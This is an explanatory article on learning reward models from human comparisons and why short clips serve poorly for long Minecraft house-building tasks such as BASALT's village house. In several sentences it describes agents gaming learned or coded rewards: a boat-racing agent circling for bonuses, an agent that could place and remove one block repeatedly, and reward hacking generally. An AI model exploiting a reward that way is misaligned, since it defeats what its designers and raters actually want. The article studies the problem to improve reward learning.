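# Why reward models trained on short clips struggle with long building tasks

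## How an agent learns from human comparisons, and why building is a hard case

A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's judgements how much reward an AI agent should get for its behaviour. Engineers use reward models for tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. In the standard method, from 2017, people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. This works for a simulated robot learning to walk or an agent learning to play Pong. It works much less well for a long, loosely described task such as building a house in the video game Minecraft, mostly because a short clip leaves out much of what people need to see to judge the work.

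### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (such as a game screen or a robot's joint angles), picks an action, and gets a number called the reward. It picks actions using a learned rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely. An episode is one complete attempt at the task.

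The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, setting γ to 0.99 is like assuming a 1% chance, at every step, that the episode ends there. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the agent ignores the fact that standing still now will keep it from a reward it could have walked to (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

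A designer usually writes the code that computes the reward. This code is hard to get right, even for games. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game that found it could circle forever collecting bonus items and never finish the race. For chores like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, it isn't clear what the code should measure.

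### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the designer's code with a reward model. Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the sum of the reward model's outputs. In the second, software cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says the two cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. The third process keeps refitting the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

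It is important to keep collecting human comparisons and updating the reward model while the agent trains, because the agent's policy keeps changing. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, where the reward model's scores are guesses. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that when human feedback stopped too early in Pong, the agent settled into batting the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point.

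The rater judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips, and r̂(o, a) for the reward model's output on observation o and action a. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

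If the rewards in the first clip sum to 2 and those in the second sum to 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting each player's chance of winning from the gap between their ratings.

Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that these predictions match the raters' answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

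$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big( y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \big)$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons and p is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip. The label y is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 if the rater chose the second, and 0.5 after a tie. In the example above, a rater who picks the first clip adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. A rater who picks the second adds 1.31, and the next update pushes the two sums towards each other or past each other. Nobody ever labels an individual step. The network has to find numbers for steps whose sums explain the choices, and over hundreds of comparisons the kinds of step that keep turning up in preferred clips end up with the higher numbers.

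The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them. They also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random (which would turn the 73% into 71%), because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. They trained several reward models, averaged them, and asked raters to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude and made performance worse on some tasks.

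The results were good for the small amount of human feedback used. A one-legged simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Meanwhile, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). On eight standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 labels from raters, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning on several. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. On Q\*bert, it never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected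 that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

### What the formula takes for granted

One assumption is that a person's choice between two clips depends only on the total reward within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return, and they think people don't choose this way. They picture two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, while the coming crash falls outside the clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because they look at where each clip ends up.

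Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most work on learning from preferences, including work on language models, still makes this assumption. Their method also counts what is expected to happen after the clip's last step. In their example, people prefer a clip where an agent approaches a goal over one where it moves away, even when its average distance from the goal is the same in both.

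The formula can still work, because a reward model can absorb some of a rater's foresight by giving high scores to situations that usually turn out well. This may explain why, in 2017, a reward learned from 1,400 simulated answers trained robots slightly better than the true reward did. But the model can only do this when the situation itself shows signs of how it will turn out.

The other assumption is that each step's reward depends only on what the reward model receives as input at that step. For the robots, the input was the current observation and action; for Atari, it was the last four frames of the game. Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that a network with memory could take in the whole sequence instead, but their tasks did not need one. In the backflip task, for example, whatever the robot did ten seconds earlier has no bearing on whether it is now rotating backwards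 at a good height. OpenAI also published a reward function for the flip that its researchers wrote by hand in two hours. The function is only a few lines long and combines six sensor readings and three motor commands, all from the same instant, yet it still produced a flip, though a less elegant one.

### A house in the style of the village

The BuildVillageHouse task breaks both assumptions. It comes from BASALT, a competition first held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, whose organisers wanted Minecraft tasks with no reward function. A short text defines each task, and people judge the agents by reading it and comparing videos of two attempts. The instructions in the documentation of MineRL, the software behind the competition, begin "Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village." The house should stand in an appropriate place, such as beside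 the village path. The agent should then give a brief tour, turning to show all the walls and the roof, and end the episode. It starts with a stone axe, a stone pickaxe and 64 each of 28 materials, from oak logs to packed ice. It has at most 14,400 steps, which is twelve minutes at Minecraft's 20 steps a second.

Building a house takes much longer than a single clip. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) collected demonstrations (recordings of people doing the task), and the average house took 391 seconds. That is about 7,800 steps, or some 260 clips of a second and a half, the length that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives for its robot tasks. People clicked the right mouse button around 180 times per house, which is a fair proxy for the number of blocks they placed, so the average clip contains less than one placed block. In many clips the builder must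 be walking, turning or looking through materials, and a rater would have to decide which of two such clips shows better housebuilding.

Long tasks are hard for the agent as well as the rater. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for a finished house shrinks to about 10⁻³⁴ of its size when discounted back to the first step. With a factor of 0.999, it still shrinks to about 1/2,500. Moving the factor closer to 1 reduces this shrinkage, but each action then shares the credit with thousands of others.

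The building task is also vaguer than the backflip, which OpenAI describes as simple to judge but challenging to specify. A village house is hard to judge as well as to specify. The right style depends on the village, since desert and snow villages use different materials, and the agent's supplies include the wrong materials along with the right ones. The organisers told the people who recorded demonstrations that they need not copy an existing house exactly and that slight deviations were welcome, which leaves open how much deviation is acceptable. The task description also gives no rule for weighing its demands against each other, so a rater has to decide whether a handsome house that damaged a bit of the neighbours' fence beats a shabby one that harmed nothing. Two sensible raters could disagree about that even after watching both builds from start to finish.

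Finally, the job is compositional. It consists of subtasks (choosing a site, levelling it, raising the walls, laying the roof, leaving a way in), and the worth of each depends on the others. A straight, level wall is good work if three more walls will meet it, but not if it blocks the village path. A roof can be one block too narrow for walls built minutes earlier, even if no single block is a mistake. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, who entered the 2021 competition, name memory and reasoning over such long-term dependencies among the main difficulties of most of its tasks in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021). The problem is worse because the agent gets a first-person picture and no map, so when it faces its own half-built wall, it cannot see the village or the other three walls. A reward model that works from the same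 picture lacks this information too. From here on, "context" means anything that affects the worth of a clip but cannot be seen in it.

Building a house is a hard case because the task is vague, long and full of steps that depend on earlier steps. The vagueness forces the trainer to rely on human judgement, and the length and dependencies make human judgement of short clips unreliable. Alongside the BASALT tasks, Milani and colleagues include one in which the agent must obtain a diamond shovel. That task is also long and has many dependent steps, but a program can reward the agent each time it gets the next item it needs, so nobody has to watch a clip. The backflip was hard to specify, but it was short.

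There is little direct evidence on how well the plain 2017 method works for building tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that one team trained a reward model on clips and saw no visible improvement in its agent, though the labels came from automatic rules rather than human raters. But we can infer from the method what is likely to go wrong.

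Raters who see a second and a half of building often have no reason to prefer either clip, so their answers carry little information. A reward model without context gives the same score to a block that completes a wall and an identical-looking block that seals the doorway. If it rewards placing a block more than it penalises removing one, the agent can collect reward by placing and removing the same block until time runs out. Subtasks that each earn a high score may not fit together as a house. The harder the agent optimises, the more likely it is to find behaviour that raises the reward model's score but that people do not want, which is called exploitation or reward hacking. If raters instead judge only finished houses, they have to watch several minutes of video for each judgement, which still doesn't show which of about 7,800 steps deserved the credit.

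## Deciding what people are asked to judge

Before fitting a reward model, whoever trains a building agent must decide what to tell the raters and how much of the agent's behaviour to show them. Raters could judge single frames, short clips, whole episodes or just the finished house. More video gives raters more evidence, but each answer takes longer and covers more steps.

### What the raters read

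Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors who judged clips a page of instructions, with a line or two on each task. For the one-legged Hopper, the contractors were to look first at whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use height to break ties. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they were to look first at whether it stood upright. On Ant, human feedback worked significantly better than feedback from simulated raters that compared the true rewards, apparently because the preference for upright robots gave the agent useful guidance on the way to running.

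For Atari, the contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, since it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. They then picked the clip in which better things happened, under two restrictions: "Only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip" and "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". They were to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a higher level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

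These rules make sense for Atari. Shooting an enemy ship is worth the same on level one as on level five, and the explosion is visible on the screen. The two clips usually start from different situations, so a rater who favoured the agent with more lives would reward it for earlier actions, which other clips already cover. If every clip gets a fair score for its own events, the scores add up to the correct total for the episode.

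In building tasks, the same rules make raters ignore much of what matters. Suppose a clip shows the agent filling a gap in a wall. The gap may be the last one in a new house, or the agent may have knocked it into a villager's house ten seconds earlier and now be patching it with the wrong stone. A rater who follows the 2017 instructions has to give both clips the same credit. Rewriting the instructions would not help much by itself, because raters still couldn't see how the agent got there.

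Instructions do change people's answers, though. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then asked them to compare short paths through it. Some learned to judge a path by the points collected along it, others by how good the driver's choices were, and both groups' answers moved clearly towards the rule they had learned. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game with a spaceship, only the points rule carried over. The researchers suspect the other rule was too tiring to apply while also learning a new game. Changing only the wording of the question shifted answers in some settings and had no significant effect in others.

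So a trainer can teach raters what to look for, but probably not if the list is long, and housebuilding has more to look for than either game.

### Frames, clips and longer clips

The 2017 experiments compared clips with single frames, though only on the simulated robots. Clips worked much better, and getting the same results from single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were significantly more helpful than shorter ones, but significantly less helpful per frame.

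Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one or two seconds because of the time raters needed. With very short clips, people took a while to work out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length of the clip. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length where this happened, and the average answer then took three to five seconds. Later researchers kept the format. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people labelling clips of running robots watched a second and a half at a time.

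By that rule, clips of building should be longer. Someone shown a patch of planks in first person has to work out which wall it is, which side of it the agent is on and where the village lies before judging anything. The Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, which may be too short for that.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. An agent trained on human feedback failed at the game, but with simulated raters, who compared the true rewards in the clips, it eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that the clips contained enough information but people had trouble reading it. Minecraft clips are probably harder to judge, because they show only what the agent is facing, while a Q\*bert clip shows the whole pyramid.

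Later work mostly supports longer clips, within limits. Knox and colleagues varied clip length in tests with simulated answers and found that longer clips improved the learned reward, by a lot in one comparison and only slightly in another. They describe a trade-off in which a longer clip covers more combinations of events but makes it harder to work out which of them the preference was about.

Assmus and colleagues put a related trade-off into a formula. Suppose a rater can watch N steps of video in total for each update of the policy, cut into clips of L steps. With high probability, the error in estimating how good the policy is then stays within this limit:

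$$\text{error} \le \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{L/N} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

where c depends only on how sure the estimate has to be, γ is the discount factor as before, and ν is the largest mistake a rater makes in guessing how things will go after the clip ends. The first term grows with L, because longer clips mean fewer of them. The second shrinks with L, because the guess about the future then concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted part of the episode. With more viewing time, the best length goes up. The researchers saw this on a simulated running robot, where the best length rose steadily as they let the simulated rater watch more.

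The formula is discouraging for building tasks. A 1.7-second clip covers 34 steps of Minecraft, and with a discount factor of 0.999, the second term, the rater's error about the future, is still 97% of ν. Halving that error requires clips of about 35 seconds, and keeping the first term unchanged then requires about twenty times as much viewing. The formula also leaves out the rater's ignorance of what happened before the clip, which is at least as serious a problem in building tasks.

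The same researchers compared clips with whole attempts, using the same amount of viewing for each. The best clip length beat every whole-attempt method on three simulated robots at the longest episodes they tried. However, this is limited evidence for using clips on long tasks. The simulated rater of each clip also had access to the reward the agent went on to collect in the rest of the attempt, which a person watching two seconds of building would not know.

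### What a whole build costs

At the other extreme, raters can watch entire builds. A ten-minute build, a little under the task's twelve-minute limit, contains about 350 clips of 1.7 seconds. Comparing two such builds means watching twenty minutes of video to get one answer. In that time, a rater who needs four seconds per pair could compare about 300 pairs of clips.

| What the rater does for 20 minutes | Answers | Steps of Minecraft behind each answer |
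|---|---|---|
| Compares pairs of 1.7-second clips | about 300 | 68 |
| Compares two ten-minute builds | 1 | 24,000 |

The 900 comparisons behind Hopper's backflip took less than an hour, but would have taken 300 hours at twenty minutes each. Earlier researchers had also spent more human time per comparison, by showing people whole attempts at much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that switching to clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

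Real raters work faster than my round figures, which assume they watch every second. Milani and colleagues had expected each comparison in the BASALT evaluations to take fifteen minutes, but house comparisons averaged 375 seconds, or just over six minutes, with a very wide spread. Two human builds of average length would take thirteen minutes to watch in full, so raters must have skipped ahead or watched agents that stopped early. Even so, the 731 house comparisons took 76 hours, enough time for about 68,000 comparisons of clips.

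A faster option is to show raters only the finished house. The agent already has to give a brief tour at the end, and if each tour lasted thirty seconds, a rater could compare two in about a minute. The tour shows the house's style, walls and roof, but it may not show the farm that the agent trampled along the way, and it doesn't show how the agent built the house.

Clips produce many more answers per hour, but the count overstates their advantage. The average clip contains less than one placed block, so many of the 300 answers would be ties or "can't tell". Comparing two whole houses produces only one answer, but that answer is about housebuilding.

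### One answer for twelve thousand steps

When people judge a whole build, their verdict doesn't show which steps made it good or bad. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It also affects clips, but a clip has a few dozen steps and each build has over 12,000.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how little one answer contains. Suppose a rater prefers build A to build B, and the reward model gave this a probability P beforehand. For every step t in build A, the loss changes with that step's reward at the same rate:

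$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\,\hat r_t} = -(1-P)$$

If P was 73%, training pushes the reward of each step in A up with a strength of 0.27, and the reward of each step in B down with the same strength. The step that set the last roof block gets the same push as the step that left a stray block in the doorway. Only other comparisons can teach the reward model to score those two steps differently, and only if some builds contain one step without the other. If the agent that builds the best roofs also breaks fences, the reward model can learn to reward broken fences.

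*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of whole attempts, even though this makes credit assignment harder, because simulated answers then match real human judgement better. Its authors suspect that the harder credit assignment caused the noise in their results.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, try to supply the missing information from another source. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, assumes that people judging behaviour attend to the few moments that sum it up. To find those moments, they train a second network, a transformer, to predict what happens next from what has happened so far. The transformer gives each earlier step an attention weight when it makes a prediction, and the method uses a step's average weight, α, to measure its importance.

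It then takes the total reward that the reward model currently gives the clip and shares it out in proportion to the weights. If the total is 10 and one step has a weight of 0.3, the target for that step is 3. Training adds a penalty for missing these targets to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preferences}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_t\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\right)^2$$

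Here Ĝ is the clip's total and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The preferences still determine which clip gets the higher total, and the weights only guide how the total divides among the steps.

On six robot-arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on average, and PEBBLE, the method it builds on, scored 0.56. A score of 1 means matching an agent trained on the true reward. On three walking and running tasks, the scores were 0.59 and 0.48. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of the answers wrong still beat PEBBLE with none wrong. Sharing the total equally among the steps was only marginally better than PEBBLE, so the weights seem to matter. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the preferences hardly counted, the agent learned nothing.

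They also lengthened the clips from 50 steps to 200, and the method worked about as well as before. I think this is weak evidence about building. PEBBLE showed a similar trend, so the test doesn't establish that longer clips need the method's extra components. A program gave the answers by adding up the true reward, so the test doesn't show whether people would tire or lose track when judging longer clips. In Minecraft, 200 steps last ten seconds, so a ten-minute build is still sixty times longer.

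The weights may also point to the wrong steps. A missing window may barely affect what the agent sees next, yet it could decide which house a rater prefers. Verma and Metcalf note that the steps that are important for the network's predictions may not be the ones that matter to a given person.

Even when a reward model scores whole clips well, training loses some information when it splits those scores into single steps. *PAWS* (2026) compares updating the policy on whole segments with updating it on single steps, and measures how well each preserves an expert's ranking of behaviours. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, segments scored 0.22 and steps 0.05. Neither score is high, and the segments were at most a few dozen steps long.

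### Marking progress within one episode

A third option, between judging short clips and giving a single verdict, is to have a rater watch one episode and mark the moments that went well or badly. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) used this method in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for agents that follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated 3D house. A person asks the agent to do something, such as put a tissue roll in the bathtub, and then gives further instructions until the five-minute episode ends.

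The team had found that people struggle to compare two different episodes. One might involve counting chairs and the other stacking toys in a different room. So the team asked raters to compare earlier and later points in the same episode.

Raters could scroll back and forth through the recording. They put a positive mark wherever the agent completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark wherever it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For an instruction to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the agent would get a positive mark each for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It would get a negative mark for picking up something else or knocking over other objects. Raters averaged 14 marks per episode, and the team collected about 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes.

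The team then trained a network to give a number U to every moment, based on everything the agent had seen and heard up to then. Training takes two moments from the same episode, t₁ and a later t₂, and looks at the marks between them:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big) & \text{if all the marks are positive} \\ -\log \sigma\big(U(t_1) - U(t_2)\big) & \text{if all the marks are negative} \\ C\,\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)^2 & \text{if there are no marks} \end{cases}$$

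Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with two moments in place of two clips. The team calls it inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling. A positive mark means U should be higher afterwards, and a negative mark means it should be lower. Without marks, U should stay about level, and C sets how strictly. If marks of both kinds lie between the two moments, training skips the pair.

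The agent's reward at each step is the change in U. In one recorded episode, a person asked for a row of yellow fruits. The reward went up when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and when it put the fruit in place, and went down when it grabbed a red one. This addresses credit assignment directly, because the raters indicate which steps deserve credit.

The agents first learned by imitating people, and reinforcement learning on this reward then improved them. In live tests, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, which was 93% of the rate for human players. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the success rate was roughly double that of imitation alone. A reward based on directly predicting the raters' marks worked less well than a reward based on comparing moments.

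In one experiment, the team asked people to have the agent build a tower, and people made up their own versions of the task by specifying which objects to use or where to put them. The team used 55,000 episodes with the imitation-trained agent to train a reward model and then a new agent. They collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and repeated the process. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people did on the same task.

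This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants to train a builder from human judgement. But a tower of toys is a much smaller job than a house. In the team's live tests, people gave 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode, so each took less than a minute and a half on average. A tower also stands in plain view, and almost every object the agent adds is visible progress. The team also had about 10,000 hours of data, from 121,000 five-minute episodes, while the BASALT dataset has 85 hours of people building houses.

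At the same rate of marking, a twenty-minute video of a house being built would give about 56 marks instead of one verdict. A rater who sees that the doorway ended up blocked can also scroll back and mark the block that caused it.

I worry more about the pairs that training skips. In a long build, two moments that are far apart will usually have both good and bad marks between them, so the remaining comparisons are mostly between moments close together. This gives the model little direct evidence about whether the agent's work between distant moments improved the house as a whole. The model has to add this up from small local changes that all count the same, so a positive mark for laying one floorboard weighs as much as one for choosing a good site.

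The Interactive Agents Team also warns that people may mostly mark what is easy to judge on the spot. The agent may then avoid any action that often gets a negative mark, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. A building agent might avoid pulling down a crooked wall or digging up the ground to level a site. The team would address this by modelling judgements of longer stretches, but that brings back the shortage of answers.

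### When raters want different houses

Two raters can disagree even after watching both builds from start to finish. One might prefer a plain house that blends in, while the other prefers a taller one with a porch. The standard method fits one reward to everyone's answers.

If 60% of raters prefer house A, the formula's best-fitting difference in total reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent trained on this reward scores highest by building A every time, so the other 40% of raters never get the house they want. The formula would give the same difference if every rater found A slightly better but sometimes chose the other house. If raters split evenly, with strong feelings on both sides, the difference is zero, just as it is for two houses that nobody can tell apart.

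When a reward model scores single steps, averaging across raters can reward a result that none of them wants. Suppose half the raters like all-oak houses, half like all-stone houses, and everyone dislikes a patchwork of the two. A reward model that scores each placed block without context will give oak and stone the same reward. A patchwork house then gets the same total as an all-oak or all-stone one, however many times raters vote against patchworks, because a sum of per-block rewards can't rank the patchwork below both.

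Disagreement between human raters may already have hurt training in 2017. On most of the Atari games, training on human answers worked about as well as or slightly worse than training on the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues list mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven rates of work as possible reasons. The contractors were judging games with a score, and judgments of houses depend far more on taste.

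One response is to choose raters who agree with the designers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a language model it trained on human preferences. OpenAI tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Raters chosen this way apply the researchers' judgement to more cases than the researchers could label themselves. This makes the answers more consistent, and is reasonable if the designers know what they want. It would partly defeat the purpose of the village house task, which leaves room for variety.

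Another response is to ask about more than the overall winner. BEDD, the BASALT evaluation dataset that Milani and colleagues published, does this. The raters first had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. They then watched two agents that had started in the same place in the same world, so nobody had to compare a desert village with a snowy one. For each pair of houses, they answered nine questions:

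- whether either player harmed the village
- who chose the better location
- whose structure seemed most like a house
- who was better at removing unnecessary blocks, or never placed any
- who was better at using the types of block found in the village's other houses
- whose house better matched the village's style
- whose house looked better
- who seemed more human-like
- who was better overall

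Raters also had to justify their overall choice in at least 100 characters. Across all four tasks, 3,049 comparisons produced 27,905 judgements. For houses, raters gave nine answers in 375 seconds, or about 42 seconds each. That is still ten times as long as a clip comparison, but each answer concerns a whole house, and the rater watches the videos only once.

The extra answers help with credit assignment, at least roughly. A poor verdict on location points to the first minute or so of the build, and a poor verdict on block types points to the steps that placed blocks. In one written justification, a rater preferred the player on the right for managing to build a house at all, but complained that it used the wrong type of block. The overall answer alone would push up the reward for everything in the winning build, including the wrong blocks, but the answer about block types pushes down the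 reward for those blocks.

The questions also separate taste from matters that most people can agree on. Raters who disagree about which house looks better may still agree on whether building it damaged a farm. A trainer could fit a separate reward to each question, then decide openly how much weight to give harm to the village relative to appearance. A single fitted reward hides that decision in an average. Milani and colleagues suggest using the dataset to develop reward models, and hope the detailed answers will help explain the overall judgments.

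No single question would be safe to use as the only reward. Milani and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. An agent rewarded only for avoiding harm could get a perfect score by standing still.

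## Giving the reward model what the clip leaves out

A reward model can score a step correctly only if the raters knew what the step did for the house and the model's input includes that information. When the agent patches a hole in a wall, the rater, the reward model, or both may lack information about whether the agent made the hole.

| Who lacks the context | How it happens | What the reward model learns |
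|---|---|---|
| Only the reward model | Raters watch the whole build, but the model's input is the current frame | An average over all the situations that look like this frame |
| Only the rater | The model's input covers the whole episode, but raters watch a short clip | The raters' guesses about what they could not see |
| Both | Raters and model both get only the clip | An average of guesses |

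The bottom row shows the standard method. Because the game is in first person, most of the house is out of view even when the reward model judges it. A trainer who controls the game could give the reward model a map of the nearby blocks. But some context is no longer in the game. For example, a map of the patched wall doesn't show who made the hole, and only a record of the episode can supply that.

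### The same block in a wall and in a doorway

Suppose placing a plank block closes a wall in 70% of the clips collected so far and seals the doorway in the other 30%. Raters know which case they are judging, but the reward model can't distinguish them because its input looks the same in both. Each comparison pairs one of these clips with a clip of the agent standing idle, which is worth 0. Raters always prefer closing a wall to standing idle, and standing idle to sealing the doorway.

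In the training data, then, the placed block wins 70% of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula matches that when

$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+1} = 0.7, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The agent now earns 0.85 for closing a wall and 0.85 for sealing its own doorway, although no rater preferred a sealed doorway to anything. More comparisons would only make the 0.85 estimate more precise. The average loss levels off at about 0.61, not far below the 0.69 that random guessing would give, and a trainer could easily blame careless raters.

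The fitted reward also depends on how often the agent seals doorways. If the agent starts to do so half the time, the reward for both blocks falls towards 0 as new clips replace old ones. If it does so 70% of the time, the reward becomes −0.85, and the agent also loses reward for closing walls.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, call this problem state aliasing. When two different histories lead to the same observation, a reward model without memory has to give both the same score, however large the network is.

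### Walls and a roof are worth more together

Context also matters because the value of one part of a house can depend on the others. Suppose walls alone are worth 1, a roof alone is worth 0 (Minecraft blocks can float, so an agent can build one), and the two together are worth 5. If a reward model gives each part a fixed score and adds the scores, scoring each part correctly on its own gives the house only 1. The least-squares fit to all three values gives the walls 2.33 and the roof 1.33, which is 1.33 too high for each part alone and 1.33 too low for the house. An agent could then get a reward of 1.33 for building only a floating roof.

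A reward that takes account of what already stands has no such trouble:

| Step | Already standing | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls | nothing | 1 |
| Lay the roof | nothing | 0 |
| Lay the roof | walls | 4 |
| Raise the walls | roof | 5 |

The rewards now add up to 5 in either order of work, because each one is the change in the build's value. Rewarding the change also helps against steps that undo each other.

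Some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole sequences of behaviour. For example, suppose an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but that direction can be any of the four. If the state records only the agent's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

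For the same reason, no such reward can make all-oak and all-stone both best while ruling out the oak-and-stone patchwork if the agent can't see the first wall when it picks the material for the second. Both can be best only if the two materials are equally good at each wall, and then oak followed by stone is just as good. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this example with two states and two actions.

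Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. That is a bad sign for housebuilding, where very different houses can all be good, but it is only weak evidence because the environments typically had four states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples, while later papers work out exactly when particular kinds of task are expressible.

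The proof applies to rewards defined on the state, and the designer chooses what the state includes. If it includes the material of the first wall, the patchwork problem disappears. In principle, the designer could include the whole history, but Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards over whole histories, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

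### Adding a memory

A memory condenses the history into something smaller. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built reward models that carry a hidden state h, a short list of numbers that the network updates at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

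Here s and a are the state and action, δ is the learned update rule, R is the learned reward and G is the predicted return for the episode. Each training example is a whole episode labelled only with its return, and training reduces the squared error between that return and G. The network therefore has to learn what to store in the hidden state without labels for that state or for individual steps.

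In their best design, one network turns each state and action into a list of features. An LSTM (a network with gates that control what it keeps and discards) uses those features to update h. A third network takes h and the current features and outputs the step's reward. Because this network receives the current features directly, h only needs to store what happened earlier.

Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks whose rewards depend on something missing from the state. In four of them, an agent moves around a flat area towards a treasure, and the state contains only its position. In the Key task, for example, each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone and 0 otherwise. The roof example has the same structure, since the roof is only worth something once the walls stand. The fifth task is a version of the Lunar Lander game in which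 the craft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

| Task | What the model has to remember | Error in predicted return, no memory | Error with the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | where the treasure has drifted to | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | whether the agent has the key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | how long the agent spent charging | 7.8 | 0.1 |
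| Lunar Lander | how long the craft has been on the pad | 2.3 | 0.5 |

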